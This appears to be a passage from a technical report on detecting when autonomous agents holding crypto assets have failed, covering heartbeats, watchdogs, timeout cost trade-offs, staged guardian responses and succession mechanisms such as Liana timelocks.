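NetSentinel's *We Built a Watchdog. It Watched the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a small failure that the usual checks missed. NetSentinel is a network security project that AI agents run with help from one person, Murray. Every 30 minutes during business hours, a watchdog script checked that each agent's machine was reachable, its heartbeat was recent and its connection software was running. One day in March 2026, a new agent received three tasks at 17:09. Two hours later it had not acknowledged or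 delivered any of them, and Murray was the first to notice because the watchdog still reported that everything was fine.

The project then added a register of pending tasks. The watchdog now raises an alarm if a task stays in the register for more than 30 minutes, so it can detect stalled work as well as a dead machine.

This approach suits agents that receive a steady stream of tasks. The example agent may have nothing to do for weeks if the price of ether is steady. Its guardians could create regular work by requiring it to add $1 to the loan's collateral every six hours. A successful payment would show that the key, the network connection and the lending contract all worked, and that the agent could pay its fees. It would not show that the agent would respond correctly to a sudden price rise. If a script separate from the agent's main program made the payments, the test would show only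 that the script worked.

### How Agent Status Protocol separates silence from a hang

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way for agents to report their condition. Version 0.1, published in October 2026, is a draft for discussion and includes no results from real deployments. The protocol only monitors agents, but a handover mechanism could use its reports as a trigger.

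Each agent registers with a status server and declares how often it will send a heartbeat, from once a second to once every 300 seconds. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 intervals, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay, it marks the agent as unreachable. For example, if an agent with a 10-second interval sends its last message at 17:01:39, the server marks it unreachable at 17:02:04. The hourly heartbeat of this report's example agent would be too infrequent for the protocol. At the longest permitted interval, the server would mark that agent unreachable 12.5 minutes after its last message.

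An agent that has hung may still send heartbeats, especially if a separate part of the program sends them. The draft therefore recommends sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop. It also defines an optional progress counter that the agent increases after each step, such as a call to a language model or an outside tool. If the agent has a task in progress and the counter does not rise for a declared period, the server marks the agent as stalled. A task that is waiting for human approval or another agent's answer does not count as in progress.

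A stuck agent could escape this check in two ways. First, an agent that repeats the same useless model call forever would keep increasing its counter. The draft partly deals with this by letting the agent declare a maximum duration for a task, after which the server may mark the task as timed out. Second, if an agent like the one with the loan has not listed "watch the loan" as a task in progress, the server will never mark the agent as stalled, however long its counter stays still.

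The protocol can also help identify faults in the reporting channel. When heartbeats stop, the server may send a request to a web address the agent has registered. If the agent responds, the server keeps it marked as unreachable but records that the probe succeeded. This suggests that the agent is running but its reports are not getting through. Guardians who saw that record would have good reason to investigate before starting a transfer.

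### Independent watchdogs and Agent-911

Agent-911 (2026) is a hackathon prototype in which three watchdog programs monitor one agent. Each watchdog has its own signing key and network node, because a watchdog on the agent's machine would stop when the machine stopped. When the agent's last heartbeat is too old, each watchdog signs a statement that the agent has failed. A coordinator program collects at least two of the three signatures and sends them to a contract, which checks them and records the failure. Anyone can then trigger the rescue, which sends tokens from a vault to a safe address.

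The developers killed the agent on the test network of 0G, a blockchain project, and published these times:

| Event | Seconds after the agent was killed |
|---|---|
| All three watchdogs had signed | 5.48 |
| The contract had confirmed the failure | 13.11 |
| The funds had reached the safe address | 20.51 |

Detection and signing took about a quarter of the roughly 20-second total, and the two steps on the ledger took the other 15 seconds. The same process took about 13 seconds when run on a simulated blockchain on the developers' own computer. The heartbeats must have been seconds apart, since detection alone could take more than an hour with hourly heartbeats. The developers did not report a false-alarm rate or any trial with an agent that had hung while its heartbeats continued.

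The three watchdogs have separate keys but all read the same heartbeat file, according to ETHGlobal's *Agent-911*, the project's description on the hackathon site. Three honest watchdogs would report a healthy agent as dead if a full disk stopped it from updating the file, and they would miss a dead agent if another program kept updating it. Requiring two signatures therefore protects against one faulty or dishonest watchdog, but not against an error in the shared heartbeat. The three nodes also used neighbouring port numbers, which suggests that the demonstration ran them on one machine.

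A better arrangement would have each watchdog observe something different. One could receive heartbeats, another could watch the agent's account on the ledger, and a third could set the agent small tasks. Gosmar and colleagues partly do this by letting other programs report on an agent. A supervisor program that runs the agent can report a crash, which overrides the agent's last self-reported status. If another agent reports repeated timeouts when calling it, the server shows this next to the agent's own report that it is healthy, so an operator can see the contradiction.

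### Ordinary activity as a sign of life

Some designs need no special signal. Marcus, a system that gives programming tasks to AI agents, counts any call an agent makes to its tools as proof that the agent is alive. Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System* lists avoiding false positives ("Slow is not dead") among its aims.

*InheritableEOA* applies the same idea to Ethereum accounts. Ethereum keeps a counter for every ordinary account and increases it with each transaction the account sends. The owner uses EIP-7702 to attach a contract to the account, then names an inheritor and a period of inactivity. To claim the account, the inheritor must prove that the counter did not change during that period. The contract checks the proof against Ethereum's record of accounts, so no outside party has to confirm the owner's absence. Any transaction from the original key cancels a pending claim.

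A change in the counter proves that someone used the key during the period. An active agent doesn't have to do anything extra to produce this change, and it is hard to fake without the key. But a healthy agent can be inactive. If the example agent had no reason to trade for 30 days, an inheritor with a 30-day waiting period could claim its account even though the agent had checked the loan every minute. The $1 payments would prevent this because they would also raise the counter.

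The proposal covers lost keys but not stolen ones. A thief who empties the account a little at a time also raises the counter, and each withdrawal cancels the inheritor's claim.

### A condition on key, history and funds

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, published in August 2026, Keisuke Suzuki describes an agent that must satisfy a three-part condition each time it acts. The agent is a very small neural network with 416 weights, all derived from its private key. It runs on a test network of the Solana blockchain. Suzuki writes the condition as:

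K valid ∧ Stream(K) advancing ∧ F_econ(K) > 0

K is the agent's key pair, Stream(K) is its recorded history, F_econ(K) is the balance of an account linked to the key, and ∧ means "and". At each step, the agent signs the step number and a fingerprint of its new internal state. It also supplies a mathematical proof that it computed this state correctly from the one recorded at the previous step. The contract checks the signature, the history and the balance, and rejects the step if any check fails.

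Suzuki tested the parts of this condition in separate runs. An agent that had to satisfy the key and history parts completed 166 steps in 2.36 days, about one every 20 minutes, with no rejected transactions. Its host restarted the controlling program twice, once after a network outage. Each time the program continued from the state recorded on the blockchain.

Those restarts show that a program can stop and still leave a complete history. The recorded history had no missing step, and the longest interval between steps was 22.1 minutes, so an observer with a one-hour timeout would not have noticed that the program had stopped. That is probably the right result when deciding on a handover, since an agent that recovers within minutes does not need a successor.

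A different agent completed 168 steps with the funds condition included. Suzuki did not keep the step times, so the run does not show how long the agent stayed active. The contract took 10,000 lamports, Solana's smallest unit of money, from the agent's account at every step, reducing the balance from 12,000,000 to 10,320,000. That left enough for 32 more steps before the balance reached the minimum of 10,000,000. In another test, Suzuki drained an agent's account below the minimum, and the contract rejected the agent's next step.

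Suzuki notes that the condition cannot force the agent to take its next step. It only checks whether a step is acceptable when one arrives, so an agent that stops permanently never fails it. A handover would need a separate timeout on the history. Passing the funds condition does not show that the agent earns enough to support itself, because anyone can top up the account. The network's transaction fees come from another account, which may be empty even when the balance that the contract checks is sufficient.

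### Four hard cases

The table shows the verdict that an observer would reach in three difficult situations. "Live" means that the expected signal keeps arriving.

| Test | Agent has hung, but its scheduler works | Agent has stopped, and a thief uses its key | Agent is healthy but cannot pay fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed heartbeat sent to guardians | Live | Live | Live |
| Challenge answered on the ledger | Live if the scheduler can sign | Live | Silent |
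| TEE report sent to guardians | Live if the scheduler is in the enclave | Silent unless the thief can forge a report | Live |
| $1 payment to the loan | Silent | Live if the thief pays | Silent |
| Ordinary account activity | Silent | Live | Silent |

Watchdogs have no row of their own because their verdict depends on which of these signals they observe.

A scheduler can keep sending heartbeats for an agent that has hung, which is an old problem in distributed systems. Kafka, which distributes streams of messages among programs, had this problem when its developers moved heartbeats to a background thread that runs alongside a program's main work. They made the change so that long but legitimate jobs would not look like crashes. To detect hung programs, Apache's *KIP-62* added a separate limit on the time between a program's requests for new work. If the program exceeds the limit, the background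 thread stops sending heartbeats and the program leaves its group.

The example agent could use the same method. Its scheduler would send the hourly heartbeat only if the main program had finished checking the loan within the past ten minutes. If the main program hung, the heartbeats would stop, which the guardians already know how to detect. This works as long as the main program cannot report a finished check without doing one.

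A thief who has stolen the agent's key is harder to detect, because the thief has every reason to keep sending heartbeats so that the guardians don't step in. A separate key for heartbeats doesn't help much. If the thief has only the spending key, the real agent keeps sending heartbeats while the thief takes the money. A TEE report has the same weakness when the agent is still running in its enclave. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that no liveness mechanism alone can reveal a compromised agent, because such an agent can send correct-looking heartbeats indefinitely.

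If a healthy agent cannot pay the fee for a heartbeat, control of its assets may be transferred unnecessarily. Sending heartbeats on the ledger can itself use up the agent's funds. At the fees in the earlier example, a plain transfer costs 0.000252 ether, so 24 heartbeats a day would cost at least 0.006 ether. A reserve of 0.05 ether would last about eight days, even if the agent did nothing else. A heartbeat that calls a contract would cost more.

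An agent that can't pay the ledger fee can still pass a liveness test if it signs its answer to the challenge and sends it to a guardian, who posts it on the ledger and pays the fee. The contract needs to check only who signed the answer. Suzuki's software already allows a third party to pay the agent's transaction fees. If the agent can sign but its fee account is empty, the guardians know they only need to add a small amount to the account.

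An agent running as two copies passes every liveness test in the table, but the copies can make conflicting trades, and each may add $10,000 to the loan when only one payment is needed. If one copy fails, the other keeps answering. Both copies have the key and run the same code, so a TEE report cannot distinguish them unless it also identifies the particular machine or run.

A linked history can prevent some of this. Suzuki sent two valid transactions at the same time, both marked as following the same recorded step. The contract accepted one and rejected the other because the recorded state had already changed. To continue, a copy that has fallen behind must reconstruct the latest internal state, which requires the inputs the other copy used. The contract still cannot determine which copy the owner meant to keep running. But a rejected step is useful evidence of a second copy, because an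 agent with only one copy should rarely send conflicting steps.

### When silence is the wrong trigger

A stolen key, a manipulated agent and an absent owner all need a trigger other than silence.

Someone other than the agent has to flag a stolen key or a manipulated agent. In Agent Status Protocol, an operator or a guardrail (a program that screens the agent's behaviour) can quarantine the agent, and the agent cannot clear that status by reporting that it is well. The operator can also cancel the agent's permission to report, in which case the server rejects its messages and eventually marks it as unreachable. A handover mechanism that responds only to silence could therefore still start a transfer after someone flags the agent. The quarantine does not stop a thief from using a stolen key.

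The ledger gives guardians some of the evidence an accusation needs, such as payments to unfamiliar addresses or trades that break the owner's rules. Guardians may not be able to tell a manipulated agent from one that has made a bad but honest decision. A transfer may be justified in either case if the losses are large enough.

Some triggers can depend on the agent's results rather than its condition. In the example, a contract could let the guardians take over if the debt stayed above 75% of the security for ten minutes. The debt would reach that level at $45,000, after a 12.5% rise in the price of ether. Outsiders could close the loan only after a further 6.7% rise. The rule would apply whether the agent had crashed, hung, run out of fee money or misjudged the market. It would not detect the theft of the free $40,000 if the thief left the loan alone, and a faulty price feed could start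 a transfer from a healthy agent.

Zhang, Daian and colleagues propose something similar for faulty contracts, prompted by a bug in the Parity wallet that froze $150 million. Their system would regularly run tests on a contract, including one for whether its funds could still move. If a critical test failed, an "escape hatch" would refund or move the assets.

To detect an orphaned agent, guardians could send the owner a yearly challenge with several months to answer. That would suit a person better than an hourly heartbeat, and it could run alongside the tests of the agent. As with any challenge to a key, a relative or thief who has the owner's key can answer it. Guardians who know the owner can phone them or ask for a death certificate, which a contract cannot do on its own.

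## How long to wait, and accidental false triggers

A timeout is the length of silence after which guardians, or a contract, treat an agent as failed. If the timeout is short, a healthy agent can lose control of the assets because a few messages were lost, which is a false trigger. A longer timeout makes this less likely but gives outsiders more time to liquidate a failed agent's loan before anyone steps in. No timeout rules out both errors, because a silent agent may still be working.

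### Why silence is not proof

If messages can take any length of time to arrive, guardians who have not received the example agent's noon heartbeat cannot tell whether the message is late or the agent has stopped, however long they wait. Any timeout they choose could expire just before the message arrives, causing a false trigger.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers programs that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one of the two values. Every message eventually arrives, but delays have no limit and the programs have no synchronised clocks. The paper proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision under these conditions if even one program may stop without warning. Guardians voting on whether an agent has failed face a similar problem, since one of them may also be offline.

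The proof shows how a group can stay undecided forever. A state of the group is *open* if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. At least one starting state must be open. Otherwise, if the starting values were changed one program at a time, changing a single program's value would at some point switch the outcome. But if that program sent nothing, the others would have no information about its value and would reach the same outcome in both cases, which contradicts the switch.

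An unlucky order of events can then keep the group in an open state. For any message awaiting delivery, some order of events delivers it and leaves the state open. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on one program's step. Yet the others must be able to decide without that program in case it has died, and they could not tell whether it had taken the step. Repeating the argument gives a run in which every message arrives, no program stops and the group never decides.

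Guardians can still vote in practice. Fischer and colleagues conclude that working systems need realistic timing assumptions or a weaker goal, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. If guardians have clocks and can rely on most messages arriving on time, they will usually reach a decision, but they may be wrong about whether the agent has failed.

### Completeness and accuracy

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg accepted that such mistakes would happen and asked which ones a system can tolerate. Their failure detector keeps a list of programs it suspects have crashed, and can add or remove names at any time.

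*Completeness* concerns missed crashes. It is strong if every working program eventually suspects every crashed one permanently, and weak if at least one working program does. *Accuracy* concerns false suspicion. It is strong if no program is suspected before it crashes, and weak if at least one working program is never suspected. Either form of accuracy may hold from the start or only after some unknown time, so combining the four versions of accuracy with the two of completeness gives eight kinds of detector.

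A failure detector can be fully complete by always suspecting every program, or perfectly accurate by never suspecting any, but it is useless either way. Chandra and Toueg showed that even the weakest of their eight kinds of detector is enough for a group of programs to reach agreement, as long as most of them keep working. A practical detector uses a timeout and lengthens it each time a suspected program turns out to be still running.

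A failure detector can learn the right timeout from its mistakes because they do little harm. A wrongly suspected program carries on as normal. If the detector keeps failing, the group may never decide, but it will not make conflicting decisions. A wrongful transfer of assets does more harm, because a late heartbeat does not bring the money back. This is closer to what happens in Isis, an earlier system that Chandra and Toueg mention, which forces a wrongly suspected program to crash so that the suspicion becomes true. When every mistake is a wrongful transfer, guardians can't safely learn the timeout from mistakes, but they could lengthen it after near misses.

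"Eventually" also sets no deadline. In *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000) proposed measuring the time taken to detect a crash, the time between mistakes, and how long each mistake lasts. In their example, two detectors are each right 75% of the time, but one makes mistakes four times as often. That detector is much worse if every mistake starts a transfer. If the agent can cancel a transfer during a grace period, the length of each mistake matters more, because the agent has to be heard from before the period ends.

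Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in the simplest timeout, which starts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. A late heartbeat starts the timer late, so the time needed to detect a crash depends on the slowest message. Their method instead schedules checks by when heartbeats are due to be sent. For example, if a heartbeat is due every hour, the guardians could wait 2 hours and 10 minutes after each due time, then check whether that heartbeat or a later one had arrived. They would then detect any crash within 3 hours and 10 minutes, however late the last heartbeat was.

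### A rising level of suspicion

A single timeout makes everyone who relies on a detector accept the same cut-off. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the cut-off with a number that rises for as long as the silence lasts. Each user then decides what to do at each level. The number is

φ = −log₁₀ P(t)

where t is the time since the last heartbeat and P(t) is the probability that the gap between two heartbeats is longer than t. Someone who treats the agent as failed when φ reaches 1 should be wrong about 10% of the time. At 2 the figure is 1%, and at 3 it is 0.1%.

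The detector estimates P(t) from the average and spread of recent gaps, which it assumes follow a normal distribution. If the example agent's heartbeats arrive 60 minutes apart on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, φ reaches 1 after 66.4 minutes, 2 after 71.6 and 3 after 75.5. On a more erratic connection with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, φ would reach 3 only after 90.9 minutes, so the detector adjusts to the network without anyone choosing a new timeout.

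These percentages are only as accurate as the assumed distribution, which does not fit lost messages well. If 2% of heartbeats go missing, most gaps are about an hour long and a few are about two hours. The detector would calculate an average of 61 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. After 110 minutes of silence, φ would be 6.3, which implies a mistake rate of one in two million. But a healthy agent would be silent for that long after about one heartbeat in 50.

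The researchers' own trial shows the same effect. Mistakes fell sharply as they raised the threshold from 8 to 12, because the detector stopped treating single lost messages as crashes. In theory, a threshold of 8 should already have allowed only one mistake in 100 million. Guardians who use φ should therefore set their thresholds from a record of past silences rather than treat it as a true probability. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (2026), a benchmark of failure detectors on real network data, describes several later designs that keep the rising scale but change the statistics used to calculate it.

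### How often a healthy agent would lose control

Suppose the guardians treat the example agent as failed after k heartbeats in a row go missing, and that each hourly heartbeat goes missing with probability 0.02, independently of the others. A false trigger occurs when one heartbeat arrives and the next k do not. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so

false triggers per year ≈ 8,760 × 0.98 × 0.02^k

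With k = 2 this gives 3.4 false triggers a year. With k = 3 it gives 0.069, or one every 15 years, and with k = 4 it gives 0.0014, or one every 730 years. Each extra miss required adds an hour to the wait and makes a false trigger 50 times rarer, so three or four misses look like plenty.

Systems built for agents use similar counts. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which several agents run a smart home. The main agent marks another as unresponsive after two missed heartbeat intervals (60 seconds by default). Gosmar and colleagues' Agent Status Protocol defaults to 2.5 intervals and does not allow servers to go below 2. A mistake does little harm in either system, so their settings are a poor guide for a mechanism that gives away $100,000. Under the protocol, any new message from the agent reverses the verdict. HearthNet reissues an interrupted task only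 if another agent is able and authorised to do it, and otherwise queues it or refers it to a person.

If one outage a year also blocks six heartbeats in a row over six hours, it causes a false trigger for every k up to 6. The yearly total of false triggers becomes 4.4 with k = 2, 1.07 with k = 3 and 1.001 with k = 4. For k = 4, the estimate that treated misses as independent was too low by a factor of about 730. Raising k from 4 to 6 adds two hours to the wait and prevents almost no false triggers. The total drops sharply at k = 7, because the outage then causes a false trigger only if there is a random miss just before or just after it, which happens in about 4% of years.

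Measured losses do cluster. For one week in April 2004, Hayashibara and colleagues sent about ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan, and about 0.4% of the 5.8 million messages went missing. Independent losses would have produced about 23,000 separate gaps, and four losses in a row would have occurred about once in 13 years. Instead, the losses came in 814 bursts. The longest lasted 1,093 heartbeats, or about two minutes, although neither computer failed during the week.

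In *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (2003), Sotoma and Madeira pointed out that Chen and colleagues' calculations assume messages are independent, while bursts of losses are very common on wide-area networks. They proposed a model in which the chance of losing a message depends on how many have just been lost. In simulations, it worked better than Chen's when losses came in bursts and about equally well when they did not. In the example, suppose 2% of heartbeats still go missing overall, but after one miss the next is missed half the time. With k = 3, the guardians would then see 22 false triggers a year instead of one every 15 years.

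Language models add further delays. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for blockchain infrastructure for agents, puts a model's median response time at 200 to 800 milliseconds, but one response in a hundred can take longer than 5 to 20 seconds. With a three-second limit on the model's answers, some normal responses would be mistaken for crashes. In this design, a helper program therefore runs beside the agent and answers heartbeats on a separate channel. This prevents those false alarms, but the helper can keep answering after the agent has hung.

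### Outages that silence many agents at once

A six-hour outage is a realistic assumption. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in Virginia disrupted services for about 14 and a half hours, and many customers could not reach Coinbase. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, took almost six hours to clear completely. Waiting for seven missed heartbeats would probably have prevented a false trigger during the Cloudflare fault but not during Amazon's.

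Blockchains stop too, sometimes on purpose. Cosmos Hub halted at 23:06 UTC on 30 November 2026 because of a critical security vulnerability, according to a notice from Figment, a company that runs validators, in Pingoru's *Cosmos Hub validator paused during network-wide emergency chain halt* (2026). Cosmos Hub's developers planned to restart it eight hours after validators with at least 67% of the voting power had stopped, so the planned halt was at least eight hours long. Starknet, a network built on top of Ethereum, stopped producing blocks on 6 October 2026 after an upgrade, according to a notice from the infrastructure company Alchemy in Pingoru's *Starknet Mainnet block production stalled* (2026).

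Solana has a better recent record. EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026) covers Fidelity research that found no reported major outage since February 2024, when one lasted about five hours. The research also found that about 20 validator identities held more than a third of the active stake. Solana needs two thirds of the stake to finalise transactions, so a fault shared by those validators could stop it.

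When a blockchain halts, an agent that sends its heartbeats as transactions can't get them through, even if it is working properly. A timeout counted in blocks pauses during the halt, but one measured in hours keeps running. After an eight-hour halt, the agent could therefore appear to have been silent for eight hours, and someone could start the transfer before its next heartbeat got through. The contract can prevent this by giving the agent an extra hour or two after a restart.

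Guardians can make a similar allowance for cloud outages by checking whether other programs at the same host have also stopped responding. If so, they can pause the waiting period until the host recovers, though this delays their response if the agent itself crashed during the outage.

High fees can stop an agent's transactions from going through while the chain is still working. On 12 March 2020, ether lost more than 40% of its value within a day and Ethereum's fees rose sharply. MakerDAO, which issues a stablecoin as loans against ether, relied on bots called keepers to bid for the collateral behind failing loans. Many keepers offered fees that were suddenly too low, and their bids got stuck. With so little competition, some bidders won about $8.3 million worth of ether with bids of zero. A bid won if no one beat it within ten minutes, which was too short when a rival's transaction could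 be stuck for longer. MakerDAO later extended the period to six hours.

The example agent's heartbeats could have got stuck in the same way, just when its loan needed attention. A transfer alone would not have solved this, because the successor would have had to pay the same high fees and the transfer would have added another transaction to the queue.

### Choosing a timeout by cost

The best timeout is the one with the lowest expected cost:

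yearly cost = false triggers × cost of each + real failures × loss during the delay

Suppose a false trigger costs $500 in fees, guardians' time and interrupted work, and the agent really fails twice a year. If the guardians wait for k misses, the average delay after a crash is k − 0.5 hours. The two cases below differ only in what can go wrong during that delay.

In the first case, the agent has a loan near liquidation. Each hour without the agent carries a 10% chance of liquidation, which costs the $2,400 reward from the earlier example. The expected loss from a failure is 2,400 × (1 − 0.9^(k − 0.5)) dollars. In the second case, the agent has no loan and holds $100,000 in stablecoins that could earn 4% a year, so each hour of delay costs about 46 cents. The false triggers in the table include the yearly six-hour outage.

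| Misses before transfer | False triggers a year | Yearly cost, loan near liquidation | Yearly cost, idle treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.43 | $2,919 | $2,218 |
| 3 | 1.07 | $1,646 | $537 |
| 4 | 1.00 | $1,981 | $504 |
| 7 | 0.04 | $2,400 | $26 |
| 8 | 0.001 | $2,623 | $7 |

For the loan, three misses is the best choice, even though it means about one false trigger a year. For the idle treasury, the best choice is eight, and waiting longer costs little. A 24-hour timeout would cost about $21 a year and would also prevent a false trigger during an outage as long as Amazon's. An agent that holds both a loan and idle funds could use a different timeout for each if its account can transfer control of them separately.

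For the loan, the best choice jumps from three misses to seven if a false trigger costs more than about $1,230, because avoiding one during the yearly outage is then worth the longer wait. A false trigger could easily cost that much if the successor sells the agent's positions at a bad time. The rule also counts the two kinds of cost separately, but they can rise together, as they did in March 2020.

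More frequent heartbeats would shorten the delay but remove only some of the risk. With a heartbeat every minute and the same 2% loss rate, four misses in a row would take four minutes and occur by chance about once in 12 years. But a six-hour outage would block 360 heartbeats, and any interruption longer than about four minutes would cause a false trigger. Guardians should therefore compare the timeout, in minutes or hours, with the length of the outages they expect, rather than rely only on the number of missed heartbeats.

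### Responding in stages

Choosing a timeout is hard mainly because a single value has to govern every response. A short silence can justify a small, reversible step even if it cannot justify a transfer of assets. Hayashibara and colleagues describe graded responses for a program that assigns jobs to other computers. At a low level of suspicion, the program stops sending new jobs to the silent computer. At a moderate level, it reassigns that computer's unfinished jobs, and only at a high level does it remove the computer from its list.

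The example agent's guardians could respond in a similar way:

| Silence | Response | If the agent was healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missed heartbeat | The account refuses new trades by the agent but still lets it add security to the loan | The next heartbeat lifts the restriction |
| 2 missed heartbeats | A guardian may move up to $10,000 of free stablecoins to the lending contract, and nowhere else | The money still belongs to the agent's account |
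| 24 hours | The successor receives full control | The agent loses control wrongly |

The exception for adding security is important. Otherwise, a lost heartbeat could stop a healthy agent from saving its own loan.

Suppose a false trigger costs only $20 at the second stage, and the payment removes the danger of liquidation. Acting after two misses then costs about $790 a year, less than half the $1,646 for the best single timeout. The full transfer can wait for a day because the urgent work is already done. This works only if someone built the limits into the account beforehand and at least one guardian, or a program acting for one, is available within two hours. If the danger came from the free funds rather than the loan, the limited power would not help.

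*MeshHeal* (2026) uses gradual and reversible steps for agents that still respond but do poor work. Because language models vary from one answer to the next, the system does not treat a single low score as a failure. It averages an agent's last eight shortfalls in quality and compares the result with the normal variation among healthy agents. Its designers chose the thresholds by experiment, to balance slow detection against isolating healthy agents. After every ten tasks, an isolated agent becomes eligible for a test that may let it return. A handover could include a similar test, such as one last challenge to the agent before the final stage.

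### The same dilemma in inheritance

In cryptocurrency inheritance, the inactive party is a person and the delays run to months. Most working products start a transfer when the owner has been inactive for a set time. The Bitcoin wallet Liana has a recovery key that becomes valid only after such a period, and the Bitcoin network enforces the delay. Prost (2026), in *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets*, objects that these products detect inactivity when they are supposed to detect death. A short delay may trigger a transfer while the owner is travelling or in hospital, but a long one postpones every rightful claim.

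The two errors differ in how often they can happen. Suppose an owner has a 1% chance each year of being out of reach for more than three months but less than a year. Over 30 years, a three-month delay has a 26% chance of at least one false trigger. A one-year delay avoids those false triggers but makes the heirs wait nine months longer for the one claim that is certain to come. The longer wait is probably better for coins in a vault. For an unsupervised agent with a loan, nine more months could be expensive. The limited powers described above would help in that case too.

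Some designs try to avoid the dilemma by using evidence other than silence. In an earlier protocol that Prost revisits, witnesses put up money to declare that an owner has died, and a waiting period starts once enough of them have done so. If the owner's account shows activity during that period, the process stops and the owner can keep the witnesses' money. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, treats longer silence as stronger evidence of death. The weaker the evidence, the longer the owner has to object, and any authenticated sign of life cancels the claim. The paper acknowledges that a person who has vanished but is still alive will eventually be declared dead. In Hu and Fangting's fictional standard, agents subscribe to a public register of deaths. If such a register existed and was reliable, agents would not need to wait for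 a long silence.

The same principle can shorten the wait for a failed agent. If the hosting company confirms that it has closed the agent's account, or a supervisor program reports a crash that a restart did not fix, guardians have good reason to act within minutes. They then need the 24-hour timeout only when the agent's silence is their only evidence of failure.

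## How control passes, step by step

After guardians or a contract determine that an agent has failed, someone must still send the right transactions in the right order before the successor controls the assets. Many designs also give the agent or its owner a last chance to object.

Five designs set out these steps in detail. Only Liana, a Bitcoin wallet intended for people, is in everyday use. ERC-8181, a draft Ethereum standard, is the only one written for AI agents. Two other proposed Ethereum standards, Succession-Controlled NFTs and ERC-7878, deal with human inheritance, and *Dead Man's Switch Cryptography* is a theoretical paper.

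### Five states between working and replaced

A commenter on *[Draft ERC] Succession-Controlled NFTs* proposed that a transfer should go through five states: active, challenged, grace period, executable and finalised. In the draft's own code, a transfer is either open or closed. The commenter argued that the extra states would make progress visible and give the owner a fixed time to stop a transfer, so ownership would not change abruptly after a period of silence.

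The comment names the states but leaves the rules to each designer. The table gives one workable set for an agent with an owner and several guardians.

| State | Who may act | What starts the next state | What cancels the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The agent spends as usual, and a guardian may challenge it | A challenge | Nothing has started |
| Challenged | The agent can still spend and may answer | The deadline passes without an answer | A valid answer |
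| Grace period | The agent can still spend, and the successor must wait | The period ends | An objection from the agent or owner and, in some designs, from a guardian |
| Executable | The successor, or in some designs anyone, may complete the transfer | Someone sends the final transaction | In some designs, an objection or any use of the old key |
| Finalised | The successor spends | None | Nothing, though the successor may hand control back |

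Another participant in the discussion suggested that owners should be able to replace an executor who challenges them too often. When an agent controls the assets, that power should belong to the agent's owner rather than the agent, because a manipulated agent could dismiss the guardians who were checking on it.

A contract can work out its current state from the time, so it does not need a transaction for every change of state. Suppose a guardian challenges the example agent at 15:00, and the rules allow one hour for an answer and 24 hours of grace. The state would be "challenged" at 15:30, "grace period" at 16:30, and "executable" at any time after 16:00 the next day. Only the challenge, an objection and the final transfer require transactions and fees.

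The final transaction is easy to overlook. Polygon, which runs blockchain networks linked to Ethereum, documents a wallet recovery with a 30-day delay. The user enters a 24-word recovery phrase and names a recipient, and the request stays visible on the ledger throughout. After 30 days the user must return to send the queued transfers, which don't complete automatically. A successor who forgets this step or cannot pay the fee receives nothing.

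Nobody looks after the assets during the grace period, because the agent is silent and the successor cannot yet sign. If the example agent stops, the successor must wait through a three-hour timeout, a one-hour challenge and a 24-hour grace period, a total of 28 hours. At the 10% hourly risk of liquidation assumed earlier, the loan has about a 5% chance of avoiding liquidation for that long (0.9^28 ≈ 0.05). A long grace period is therefore reasonable for an account with a risky loan only if someone can add collateral in the meantime.

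IPTF, a privacy group within the Ethereum project, describes the length of the delay as a trade-off. A 36-hour delay lets a holder who has lost access recover it sooner, while a 14-day delay gives more protection against a thief who has secretly stolen a key. In its example, three of five guardians propose a new key after a holder loses a phone, and the proposal can be cancelled within 48 hours.

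A person may take days to notice such a proposal, but a working agent can check the ledger every minute, so an hour would be enough for it to object if its messages could get through. But whatever silenced the agent may also block its objection. An agent caught in Amazon's 14-and-a-half-hour outage could have missed a 12-hour grace period, but would have had time to object during a 24-hour one. If the owner is also supposed to have a realistic chance to object, the period has to be long enough to cover a long flight or a hospital stay.

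### Liana and keys that become valid with age

Bitcoin's ledger records separate coins instead of account balances. Each coin comes from a payment and has its own conditions for spending. Wizardsardine's *Liana* is a wallet in which the owner's primary key can always spend, while a recovery key can spend only after a period of inactivity. For each coin, the condition is:

primary key, or (recovery key and age of coin ≥ N blocks)

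Either side of the condition can require several keys, and a wallet can have more than one recovery route. In one example from Wizardsardine, the owner can always spend alone, and the recovery route requires any two keys held by a group that includes the owner's spouse.

The Bitcoin network enforces the delay through a *relative timelock*, which counts blocks from the moment the wallet receives the coin. Blocks arrive about ten minutes apart, so N = 4,320 gives a delay of about 30 days. Bitcoin limits N to 65,535, or roughly 15 months. According to Liana's documentation, an owner must spend each coin at least once every N blocks to keep the recovery key locked. Liana provides a button that does this by sending the coin back to the owner's wallet, which starts a new timelock.

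Liana has no challenge and no grace period. A coin goes from active to executable when its timelock ends, without any announcement, but the primary key still works. An agent that comes back online an hour after the 30 days end can refresh its coins and lock the recovery key again, as long as the successor has not already taken them. If the agent and the successor try to spend the same coin at the same time, the network accepts only one transaction.

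Because each coin has its own timelock, control passes one coin at a time. Suppose an agent receives 0.3 bitcoin on 1 March and 0.2 on 20 March, then stops for good. With a 30-day delay, the successor can take the 0.3 from 31 March but must wait until 19 April for the 0.2. Separate timelocks can also cause a false trigger. If a working agent makes daily payments from its newest coins and never spends an old one, the successor could take the old coin.

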